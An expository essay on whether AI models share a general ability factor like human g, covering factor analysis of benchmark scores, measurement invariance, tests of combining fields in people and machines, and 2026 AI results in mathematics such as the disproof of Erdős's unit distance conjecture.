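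Factor analysis also assumes that the subjects are independent, but many AI models are closely related. Anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and upload the result under a new name. If four unrelated models each have a hundred such copies, the table has about 400 rows but little more information than a table of four. Test scores from four models can easily be highly correlated by chance, and treating the copies as independent makes that correlation look like strong evidence.

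Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and discarded 85% of them for this reason, partly by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters. Larger samples with looser rules gave very similar results. However, two models derived from the same one could both remain in the sample if their makers had named them differently. Zhu's data had a milder version of the problem, since one model could appear at several levels of reasoning effort. Keeping one row per model raised the first factor's share to 90.2%, so repeated entries weren't the reason it was large.

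Even unrelated models have learned from much of the same internet text. Krakauer points out that this could make scores correlate without any shared mechanism of thought. If one developer collects more text about everything than another does, its model will know more chemistry and more history, though learning chemistry did not help it learn history. This explanation resembles Thomson's, which attributes *g* to overlapping processes.

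Deliberate practice could have the same effect. Developers know which benchmarks customers look at. A company that trains on similar questions for all of them will do better on all of them than one that doesn't, and the resulting factor would partly measure how much companies prepared for the tests. Zhu mentions a related analysis in which removing benchmarks flagged for contamination (models may have trained on the answers) hardly changed the ranking of models. This suggests that leaked answers have little effect on the ranking, but the analysis can't detect practice on similar questions that nobody has flagged.

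### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer also compared models released within a few months of each other, which nearly eliminates the time trend. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. The last group includes the first models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose while companies were all building larger versions of the same design, then fell as they began to specialise.

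The 64% figure is too unreliable to support any conclusion, as Krakauer more or less accepts, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the seven models of the middle period, which removes any real connection between the tests, and the first component still reached 64% one time in twenty. With only four models, a figure that high would occur by chance even more often.

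The earlier drop is better supported but still uncertain. It compares only eight models with seven, and a more mundane explanation is that by late 2024 the leading models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. When all the models score between 90 and 95, small chance differences determine their ranking and correlations fall, whether or not any model has specialised. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026, which includes many reasoning models, still has a dominant factor, although it also mixes models of different ages.

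Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, which Krakauer takes to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five tests depend about equally on the first component, removing it makes each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others. The average correlation then has to be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

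In those remainders, competition mathematics correlated with graduate science questions, and school arithmetic correlated with writing short programs. The same two pairs had the highest correlations when Krakauer removed only the time trend. This looks like the beginning of a hierarchy, with broader abilities underneath a general one, though the evidence comes from 19 models.

### Ability or achievement

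Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", and left open whether it is general achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that the models acquired from training. Many of their tests covered school or professional subjects, and a model trained on the textbooks may be able to answer without working anything out. They also had no good test of fluid reasoning, such as matrix puzzles.

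Ilić and Gignac recall a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new battery of IQ tests. At the first level, programmers could add data and algorithms after seeing what the battery required. At the second, the machine could use only the data and algorithms it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models partly meet the requirement for the second level, because developers are at least supposed not to train them on the tests.

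Haznitrama and colleagues supplied some of the missing tests by adapting three that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. A program generated the text versions of the matrices, so the exact puzzles were new. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated 0.86 with the average on eleven ordinary benchmarks. Such a close correlation with tests like card sorting would be surprising if the general factor were only memorised schoolwork.

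The picture version of the matrices, by contrast, correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Matrix puzzles are among the better measures of *g* in people, so this seems to count against a similar factor in models. However, the models were generally much worse with pictures than with text, and some of their explanations described shapes that weren't there. When a model misreads a puzzle, its answer doesn't show how well it reasons. With so few models tested, the result is mainly a reason to run more tests.

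Calling the factor "achievement" suggests that it should disappear on material the models couldn't have practised. So far it hasn't, but nobody has tried a wide range of new tests on many models. Until someone does, "ability" seems the safer word, because it leaves open where the ability came from.

### Measurement invariance

Suppose a school gives a mathematics test, written in English, to native speakers and to pupils who are still learning the language. The test measures mathematics in the first group, but in the second it also measures English, so two pupils who are equally good at mathematics can get very different marks.

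Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of an ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply this requirement to AI. They add a starting level to the one-factor model:

score = starting level + loading × ability + error

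Researchers check invariance by estimating these quantities separately in each group. If the loadings differ, the test doesn't measure the ability in the same way in both groups. If only the starting levels differ, the test is easier for members of one group than for equally able members of the other.

A test's loading determines how strongly a high score indicates general ability. If a person scores two standard deviations above the human average on a test with a loading of 0.8, the best estimate of their general ability is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the same test had a loading of only 0.1 among AI models, the best estimate for a model scoring two standard deviations above the average model would be just 0.2 standard deviations above average in general ability. Lists of IQ scores for chatbots rest on the unstated assumption that the human loading applies to AI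 models.

A low score on the box-searching test points to poor memory in a person but, in a model, to trouble using information it already has. A person looks for tokens one box at a time and has to remember which boxes are finished. Eleven people averaged 0.900 out of 1 from memory and 0.981 with a written record of their moves, so memory limited their scores. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when it received the same information as text alongside the picture.

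*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which models answered exam questions written for people. Questions that people found hard were often hard for models too, but how closely the order of difficulty matched varied widely between subjects and tests. Ten models' answers to 1,031 questions from a national exam in Brazil made the questions look easier than they were for people.

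Most direct checks of invariance have used personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from human ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models given one such questionnaire tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers could look consistent by the usual statistic and still not group into the five traits the questionnaire is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores failed to match how the models behaved in practical tasks and sometimes suggested the opposite behavior.

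These failures are a warning, but questionnaires collect self-descriptions, while a mathematics problem has a right answer that a model can't reach by being agreeable. The evidence against invariance is weaker for ability tests, and it may weaken further as models improve. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with roughly the same versions of the tests as people did, but the other eight models showed no such similarity.

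The AI factor could be real even without invariance between people and models, because it describes how AI models differ from one another. But it might be quite unlike human *g*, so researchers couldn't assume that it predicts job performance, as human *g* does.

### An experiment that could settle it

More leaderboard data won't separate these explanations, because newer models are usually also larger, better trained and more thoroughly prepared for the tests. A developer could separate them by training, for example, 320 models from scratch, ten for each combination of four sizes and eight mixtures of training text, and testing them all in the same week. Google has done a small part of this. Ilić and Gignac describe a test of its PaLM 2 model at four sizes on 27 benchmarks, in which larger versions did better, though not at the same rate on every test.

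The tests would have to be new, private and much more varied than the usual benchmarks, with several for each ability, including memory, spatial reasoning and learning from feedback. If a few hundred people answered the same questions, researchers could directly compare the loadings for people and AI systems.

The explanations for the factor predict different results. If the factor comes from the time trend or from test preparation, it should mostly disappear among these models. If it comes from how much text developers collect, removing chemistry text from a training mixture should lower chemistry scores without changing scores on unrelated tests. If size provides a general capacity, larger models should do better on everything, including puzzles unlike anything in their training text. And if growth in one ability promotes growth in others, as van der Maas and colleagues proposed for children,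 extra training in mathematics should raise scores in fields that involve no mathematics more than the same amount of extra training on something else.

The models would have to be small to be affordable, and small models may not behave like the largest ones. But the experiment would let researchers change one suspected cause of the general factor at a time while keeping the others fixed, which psychologists can't do with people.

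## Does a high general factor in people mean skill at combining fields?

In an IQ battery, the test-taker defines words, then rotates shapes in her head, then repeats digits, and the psychologist scores each test separately. Psychologists calculate the general factor, *g*, from the correlations between such scores. The calculation uses no information about whether anyone can apply two abilities to one problem.

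Suppose a drug stopped people from using knowledge of two fields in the same train of thought but had no other effect. People who took it could no longer expose the forged letter, even if they knew both the chemistry and the history. But they would still define words, rotate shapes and repeat digits as well as before, so their test scores and *g* would stay the same. Some tests do mix abilities (an arithmetic word problem takes reading as well as calculation), but each problem still belongs to a single field.

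A high *g* therefore doesn't guarantee skill at combining fields, though it may still predict it. Similarly, a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee skill at mental rotation, yet the two correlate. Since nearly all mental tests correlate positively with each other, a good test of combining fields probably would too. The standard test batteries can't show how strong that correlation is, because combining fields isn't one of the broad abilities in CHC theory.

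Correlations across a population are also a poor guide to how one person's abilities work together. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) reports that over six months of repeated tests, the abilities that rose and fell together differed from person to person.

### Creative achievement

Psychologists have more evidence about creative achievement, which often involves combining ideas. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) pooled 30 studies with 21,748 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement. The correlation was 0.19 for science, 0.09 for the arts and 0.06 for everyday creativity such as cooking and humour.

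A correlation of 0.16 means that intelligence accounts for about 2.6% of the variance in creative achievement. If both measures followed a bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence would have a 55% chance of above-average creative achievement, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The true link may be stronger. Karwowski and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.21 after a rough correction for measurement error. They also left out studies of gifted students, and their participants were 27 years old on average, so many hadn't had time to achieve much. On the other hand, *The Road to Creative Achievement* describes a study in which intelligence and creative potential both predicted achievements up to 20 years later, but creative potential was the better predictor.

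Creative achievement is also an imperfect stand-in for integration. Most of the studies used a questionnaire that asks how far a person has got in each of ten fields, from no training to awards. A novelist can score well without using any other field. A chemist who also dances gets credit for both, even if she never connects them, so the total partly measures breadth.

Some psychologists think that intelligence matters for creativity only up to a point, often set at an IQ of 120. This threshold hypothesis grew out of the idea that intelligence is necessary for high creativity but not sufficient. In *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) say it is a mistake to infer a threshold from that idea. If intelligence is necessary but not sufficient, very creative people will be intelligent and many intelligent people won't be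 creative, but the relationship between intelligence and creativity doesn't have to change at 120.

The evidence for a threshold is inconsistent, and Weiss and colleagues mostly blame the methods of analysis. One common method, splitting people into a high and a low group, can make a threshold appear where none exists. Suppose the correlation between IQ and creativity is 0.30 in the whole population, both follow a bell curve, and the relationship is the same at every level. If a researcher splits the sample at an IQ of 120, the correlation will be about 0.26 in the lower group and 0.13 in the upper one. People above 120 differ less from one another in IQ than people below it do, so IQ explains less of the difference in their creativity.

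Studies of very able people are evidence against a strict threshold. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* reviews a long-running study of mathematically precocious children, in which early test scores predicted later patents, publications and university tenure. These outcomes measure achievement better than a questionnaire does, but a patent may still draw on only one field.

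### Training, knowledge and specialisation

If people had a general power that worked in every field, practice in one demanding field might strengthen it for all the others. *Cognitive Training* combines 14 meta-analyses (21,968 participants) of training in working memory, video games, music or chess. The training improved performance on similar tasks, but its effect on dissimilar tasks was negligible and disappeared after corrections for placebo effects and publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results).

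This evidence is about transfer, and people who have studied two fields can combine them without transfer. But the results suggest that nobody learns a second field just by practising the first.

High *g* might help people combine two fields by making both easier to learn. Raymond Cattell proposed in 1941 that babies are born with fluid ability and use it to build crystallised ability, according to *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*. On this investment theory, people who reason well should end up with more knowledge to combine.

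The evidence is mixed on Cattell's idea that fluid ability helps build crystallised ability. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found that fluid ability didn't significantly predict gains in crystallised ability. A year is short, though, and the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* cites a study of preschool children that supports Cattell, and other studies that found no effect or the reverse.

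Even if Cattell was right, investment doesn't guarantee a useful mix of knowledge. *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* explains that school largely determines what people know until adolescence, and that their choices of study, work and leisure matter more afterwards. A brilliant student who becomes a chemist may know less history at 40 than she did at 18.

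High scorers may also have more uneven abilities, since Spearman found that the correlations between tests tend to be weaker among them. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren grouped by verbal reasoning score. One component accounted for 43.6% of the variance in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers.

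If this pattern holds generally, someone with a very high IQ may be much better at one of the two fields a problem requires than at the other. But the pattern is uncertain. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found a difference in the same direction among British twins aged 7 to 10, but it was mostly not statistically significant. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed in a simulation that illness or low motivation could produce the pattern, because a pupil who is ill does badly on every test, which makes the tests look more closely related among low scorers.

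### Fodor and Mithen on connected minds

Some theories treat combining knowledge as the core of human intelligence. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor separated specialised input systems, such as vision, from the central systems that form beliefs. Input systems can't use most of what a person knows. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

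Central thought may draw on anything a person knows. A detective can't tell in advance whether solving a case will depend on a train timetable or a kind of pollen. Fodor modelled this on science, where a fact from any field may bear on a theory in any other. He wrote that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only someone can think of a way to connect them.

Fodor was describing a freedom that all healthy people have. If he was right, integration could be essential to intelligence and contribute nothing to *g*, just as colour vision can be essential to a matrix puzzle without explaining differences in scores. But people differ in how well they use this freedom. Fodor also doesn't explain how anyone finds the one relevant fact among thousands, a problem on which he thought cognitive science had made almost no progress.

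The archaeologist Steven Mithen argued in *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996) that this freedom evolved late. He thought that early humans, including Neanderthals, had a general intelligence alongside specialised ones for toolmaking, social life and the natural world, which worked largely separately. Neanderthals made excellent stone tools and knew a great deal about animals, but they apparently didn't design different weapons for different prey. Mithen argued that in modern humans the specialised intelligences began to work together, which he called cognitive fluidity. His evidence included an Ice Age ivory figure from Germany with a human body and a lion's head.

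On Mithen's account, general intelligence existed long before the ability to combine fields freely, so one doesn't guarantee the other. However, he uses "general intelligence" to mean a set of all-purpose learning rules, not a statistical factor. The archaeological evidence for his account has also weakened since. Mithen took the lack of bone tools as a sign that Neanderthals didn't apply their toolmaking skill to animal materials, but in 2013 archaeologists reported specialised bone tools that Neanderthals had made about 50,000 years ago, probably for working hides.

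### Integration in the brain

Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory in 2007 after reviewing 37 imaging studies. The theory attributes intelligence to cooperation between brain regions. *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* outlines the steps. Regions at the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears, and the parietal cortex extracts the important information. Frontal regions then find a solution, and the anterior cingulate helps select the response.

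A person goes through these same steps to solve a matrix puzzle, which requires no knowledge of any field. The theory is about integration between parts of the brain, and good communication between them doesn't show that someone will connect chemistry with history.

Aron Barbey's *Network Neuroscience Theory of Human Intelligence* (2018) extends the idea to the whole brain, attributing *g* to how flexibly the brain moves between patterns of activity. In this theory, crystallised ability uses patterns that are easy to reach, and fluid ability uses harder ones. The theory also gives an important role to small-world organisation, in which regions form tightly connected local groups and a few long-range links keep the paths between groups short.

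Anderson and Barbey compared five theories in *Investigating cognitive neuroscience theories of human intelligence* by predicting the *g* scores of 297 adults from scans of their brains at rest. For both the parieto-frontal theory and Barbey's theory, the best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the actual scores, explaining about 6% of the variance. When they divided the brain into smaller regions, the correlation fell to 0.08 or less for the parieto-frontal model but stayed between 0.17 and 0.22 for Barbey's.

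The most recent test to support the theory is *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), by Ramsey Wilcox, Barbey and two colleagues, who combined scans of brain wiring and activity from 831 young adults. People with higher *g* had more pronounced small-world organisation, and weak long-range connections helped to predict their scores. Petrova (2026) reports in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* that whole-brain models also predicted intelligence better than models of any single network.

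Other large studies contradict the small-world result. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) found no significant link between *g* and small-world organisation in any of four samples totalling more than 2,000 people. *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked* (Molloy, Taxali and colleagues, 2025) found no meaningful link in 5,937 children aged 9 to 10 or in 847 adults from the Human Connectome Project, which Wilcox also used. Both studies measured only activity at rest, so the disagreement may come from how each team defined a connection.

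There is better evidence that *g* depends on many parts of the brain. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) used brain-wiring data from 38,824 people and found links with *g* in every lobe, though most were small. Some of these links partly reflected brain size, since the number of connections the scans detected correlated 0.80 with total brain volume.

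Different tests also seem to put the brain into different states, rather than one general "intelligent" state. Soreq, Violante and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences*, trained a program to identify from brain activity which of 12 tests a person was taking. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, and it was more accurate for people who performed better. Good performance on separate tests may depend partly on a distinct brain state for each task. None of these studies gave people a problem that required two fields.

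### Fish oil and unusual references

The history of science has better examples. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had reached by reading existing papers. In Raynaud's disease, cold or stress narrows the blood vessels in the fingers until the fingers turn white. One group of papers reported that many patients also had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped together easily. Another group reported that fish oil thins blood, reduces clumping and helps vessels relax. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

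The two groups of papers didn't cite each other, and Swanson found no earlier publication that made the connection. He called such a result "undiscovered public knowledge" because every part of it was already in print. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, but not in the others.

Swanson's case resembles the forged letter example, but with real experts. The inference is short, and any of the specialists could have followed it once they had both sets of facts. Swanson had trained as a physicist, not a doctor, but he had read both literatures and they had not. No IQ test measures that experience. A single success proves little about discoveries in general, and some combinations surely require far more reasoning.

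Brian Uzzi and colleagues looked for a general pattern in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), using 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of journals that appeared together in a paper's references and compared its frequency across the whole literature with its frequency after they had shuffled the citations at random:

*z* = (actual frequency − average frequency after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

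If a pair appears 150 times and shuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, its *z* is 5, and the combination is conventional. If it appears 70 times, its *z* is −3, and the combination is unusual. Uzzi and colleagues described each paper by the median *z* of its pairs and by the 10th percentile, which reflects its more unusual combinations. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations after eight years.

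| Typical pair of references | Some unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 9.1 |
| Highly conventional | No | 5.8 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.3 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.1 |

The most successful papers added a few unusual combinations to a very conventional base. This fits Swanson's case, where each half of the argument was ordinary medicine. Teams were also 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material. A chemist and a historian who talk to each other can expose the letter even if neither could alone. The ability to combine fields may therefore belong to a group, and any one member's IQ may be a poor measure of it.

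A paper can cite two journals without using their ideas together, and the number of citations it receives reflects attention as well as quality. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans argued in 2014 that differences between disciplines account for part of the pattern. Uzzi and colleagues had no test scores for the scientists, so their data can't show whether people with high *g* write more of these papers.

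*g* probably helps people combine fields to some extent. It predicts how well people do at school, and someone who learns quickly can master a second field sooner, so test scores are a reasonable guide to who could acquire the necessary knowledge. But they don't show which fields a person has studied, or whether she will notice without being prompted that a fact from one matters in the other.

Psychologists could measure that last step directly. They could teach volunteers the facts about fish oil and about Raynaud's on different days, mixed in with many other facts, check that everyone had learned both sets, and record who made the connection without a hint. If combining fields is like a typical mental test, *g* should account for 40 to 50% of the differences between people. A result closer to the 2.6% for creative achievement would suggest that combining fields is largely a separate skill.

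## How the combining of fields is tested in machines

Researchers who report that an AI model can combine fields may rely on any of four kinds of evidence. Some measure coverage by testing the model in many fields, one at a time. Some look for transfer, in which training in one field improves results in another. Others test joint use by setting tasks that each require two or more fields or skills. And some credit the model with a discovery that connects separate fields. A model can show both coverage and transfer without combining fields.

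### Coverage and transfer

The best-known benchmarks measure how well a model covers different fields. MMLU has exam questions in a wide range of subjects, and GPQA has expert-level science questions. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu et al., 2026) points out that such benchmarks treat each question separately and don't control how a question mixes fields.

A test measures only coverage if the panel of experts, working in separate rooms, would score as well on it as the system does. MMLU is an example, because the panel could get top marks on it.

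The same is true of some research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months, while his team took a day or two and weren't experts in many of the areas. This shows breadth, but a separate specialist for each problem could have done the same.

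To test for transfer, a developer could train two copies of a model that differ only in how much chemistry they have read, then compare them on biology. Comparisons of existing models are much harder to interpret. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on questions about laboratory evidence. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four that specialise in science averaged 25.0%. Broad training may have helped, but the models also differed in size and training methods. Even a model that learned biology faster because it knew chemistry might never use both on the same problem.

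### A baseline for combined tasks

Suppose a model gets 90% of chemistry steps right and 80% of history steps right when it faces them separately, and each combined task needs one step of each kind. If its errors are independent and combining costs nothing, it should get

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

or 72% of the combined tasks. This is lower than either separate score, so a drop on combined tasks is not in itself a sign of trouble. A score of 55% would be. The model would be failing 17 tasks in every hundred for some reason other than the separate steps, perhaps because it didn't notice that the second field mattered.

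The errors on the two steps may not be independent. If the tasks are about obscure towns, the model may tend to fail both steps of the same task, so fewer tasks fail overall and the expected score rises to as much as 80%. If the errors never fall on the same task, 10% of tasks fail on chemistry and another 20% on history, leaving 70%. So the expected score is always between 70% and 80%, and 55% is a deficit however the errors are related. The range is much wider for weaker models, such as 0 to 50% for a model that scores 50% on each step.

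A more serious assumption is that the steps are as hard in the combined tasks as they were when tested alone. If the tester wrote harder chemistry for the combined tasks, a model could score 55% even if it had no difficulty combining the steps. The tester can fix this by also testing the same steps separately, using the same facts.

Other failures of the assumptions raise the score. On a four-option question, a model that gets a step wrong can still guess the right answer, which raises the expected score from 72% to 79%. The case and its conclusion may also have been in the model's training data, so it could beat the baseline without combining fields.

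A score is also less reliable when the test has few tasks. A model whose true success rate is 72% will score 55% or lower on a 20-task test about 8% of the time, but almost never on a 100-task test.

If the deficit is real, the tester can narrow down its cause by repeating the tasks with the two relevant facts in the prompt. A model that now succeeds can reason from the facts once it has them, so it had earlier failed to recall them or to recognize that they belonged together.

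### The compositionality gap and Skill-Mix

Ofir Press and colleagues published an early measurement of this kind in 2022. They asked GPT-3 family models questions about celebrities and general knowledge that required two facts in sequence. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) summarises their finding that the models consistently failed on combined questions even when they could answer both parts. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

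The 2025 paper defines the gap as the proportion of examples on which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. One of its tasks combines finding a book's author with finding that author's year of birth. If a model gets both steps right for 72 out of 100 books, but the combined question right for only 55 of those 72, the gap is 17 out of 100, or 17%. This calculation doesn't assume that errors on the two steps are independent, because the tester counts the 72 directly.

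The gap also appeared in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. These models had to go straight from the book to the year, so the results don't show how well they would do if they could write down the author's name first. The two steps also often belong to the same field, as with books and authors. The question makes clear which facts the model needs, whereas the forged letter was hard because nobody knew that the dates of a dye and a blockade were related.

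*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can combine skills without relying on memorized text. The evaluator picks a few skills at random from a list and has the model write a text that uses all of them. With 100 skills there are 4,950 possible pairs, but about 75 million possible sets of five. Even a model that had read most of the internet would be unlikely to have seen an example of every set, so it would have to write something new.

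Asking a model to write a text that shows a random combination of skills is a good way to rule out copying, and testers could use random combinations of fields in the same way. But the instructions name the skills, so the model doesn't have to work out which ones it needs. The text can also show two skills in separate sentences, with neither depending on the other.

### Interdisciplinary benchmarks

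Gong and colleagues built a benchmark that varies how many scientific fields each session of connected questions draws on, from one to four. It has 8,598 sessions covering 20 fields. The table gives the averages for six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions with definite answers.

| Fields in the session | Successful sessions | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 28.8% |
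| 2 | 28.1% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 18.2% |

The results of Gong and colleagues only partly support their description of a "reasoning collapse" that speeds up as the number of fields grows. Recall, which measures how much of the right answer a model gives, fell a little faster with each added field. But nearly all of the drop in successful sessions came between one field and two, and sessions with four fields went about as well as those with two. On open-ended questions, the same models did better with four fields than with three.

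The benchmark combines fields whose questions resemble each other, to make the sessions realistic. It therefore measures how models handle closely related fields, but provides little evidence about pairs as far apart as chemistry and history. Newer models have also outperformed the ones in the table.

Han and colleagues tested more recent models on 1,116 questions from real research in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most of the questions depend on images such as spectra or microscope pictures. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest with 54.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53.7%. Across all 28 models, the average was 38.6% on the 602 questions within one discipline and 32.0% on the 514 that crossed disciplines. The average was about the same for questions from one subfield (39.5%) and two (39.3%), but lower for questions from three (32.7%) and four (30.5%).

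Whether the 6.6-point difference shows that models have trouble combining disciplines depends on the baseline. If a cross-disciplinary question is like two single-discipline questions in a row, the expected score is roughly 0.386 × 0.386, or 15%, and the models did more than twice as well as expected. They did worse than expected if it is instead like a single question of ordinary difficulty, with an expected score of 38.6%. Determining which baseline applies requires testing the steps separately. Han and colleagues accept that the number of fields isn't a measure of difficulty. They also found that the largest category of errors, at a median of 33.4% per model, was reading images imprecisely, which is a problem in any discipline.

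*IDRBench* (2025) is closer to a test of discovery. It uses published papers from six disciplines and identifies those that integrate ideas from earlier papers in different fields rather than only cite them. Language models of the time couldn't reliably tell real integration from apparent integration, and reasoning models sometimes did worse.

Testers can check a model's answers against published papers, but this method has two problems. A model may remember a combination from its training data, and a good combination that nobody has published would count as a mistake. To avoid both problems, testers would have to use only models trained before a certain date and wait to see which of their proposals turned out to be right. Don Swanson's idea about fish oil, for example, was not tested in a trial until three years after he proposed it.

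### Why had models made so few connections?

Swanson found his connection by reading two groups of medical papers. A language model is trained on far more text than he read, so it ought to find such connections often. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking a guest why models that had memorised almost all human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much memorised would notice when the cause of one symptom pointed to a cure for another. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made connections and nobody had asked them. By 2025 he was less sure, and wrote that Patel had received no good answers.

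In 2026 there were several candidates for an answer, all in mathematics, where a proof can settle whether a new connection works.

### Distances in the plane

The clearest case is the unit distance problem, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Placing the points in a row, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 pairs. Erdős did slightly better with a square grid and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the maximum is *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

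In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved him wrong. Nine mathematicians explained the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The model found arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a tiny amount (about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the mathematicians' simplified version). This amount doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so the conjecture is false.

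The solution applies algebraic number theory to a problem in discrete geometry, two fields that Erdős's grid had already connected. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, 12 points are exactly 5 units from the centre, including (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). At a distance of 65 there are 36, because 65 is 5 × 13 and both are primes of a kind that provides many such points. Erdős chose a distance with many prime factors of this kind, then shrank the grid until that distance was 1.

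Number theorists treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the number *a* + *b*√−1. The model replaced this number system with a sequence of larger and larger ones, in which a fixed set of primes split into more factors as the systems grew. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that suitable sequences exist. The numbers in such a system form a lattice in many dimensions, and the model projected part of this lattice onto the plane to get its points.

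People guided the model very little. According to Alon and colleagues, it generated the proof in one go, and people then improved the writing with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They quote a passage from the model's reasoning that ends with "Number fields deserve a closer look." But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside experts saw only an edited version of this reasoning, so they couldn't check everything that led up to that remark.

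Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says that the ideas came from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, called the construction a "natural, albeit highly non-trivial, generalisation" of the original grid. Others had already used similar sequences of number systems to design codes and pack spheres, so the approach had precedents.

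Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how far a proof is from what experts already know by finding the shortest list of hints that would let them reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid to other number systems, and to try a sequence of ever larger ones. Gowers thinks this list is fairly short, even allowing for how surprising the first hint was. He guesses that an expert would have needed a much longer list to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's earlier proof about a related problem. The measure is informal, but it suits the combining of fields well, since connecting distant fields should require a long list of hints or a very surprising one.

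Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another conjecture by Erdős, about the sums and products of sets of real numbers.

### The Riemann results

Three other results from 2026 concern the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's infinitely many "nontrivial zeros", the points that matter for the primes, lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

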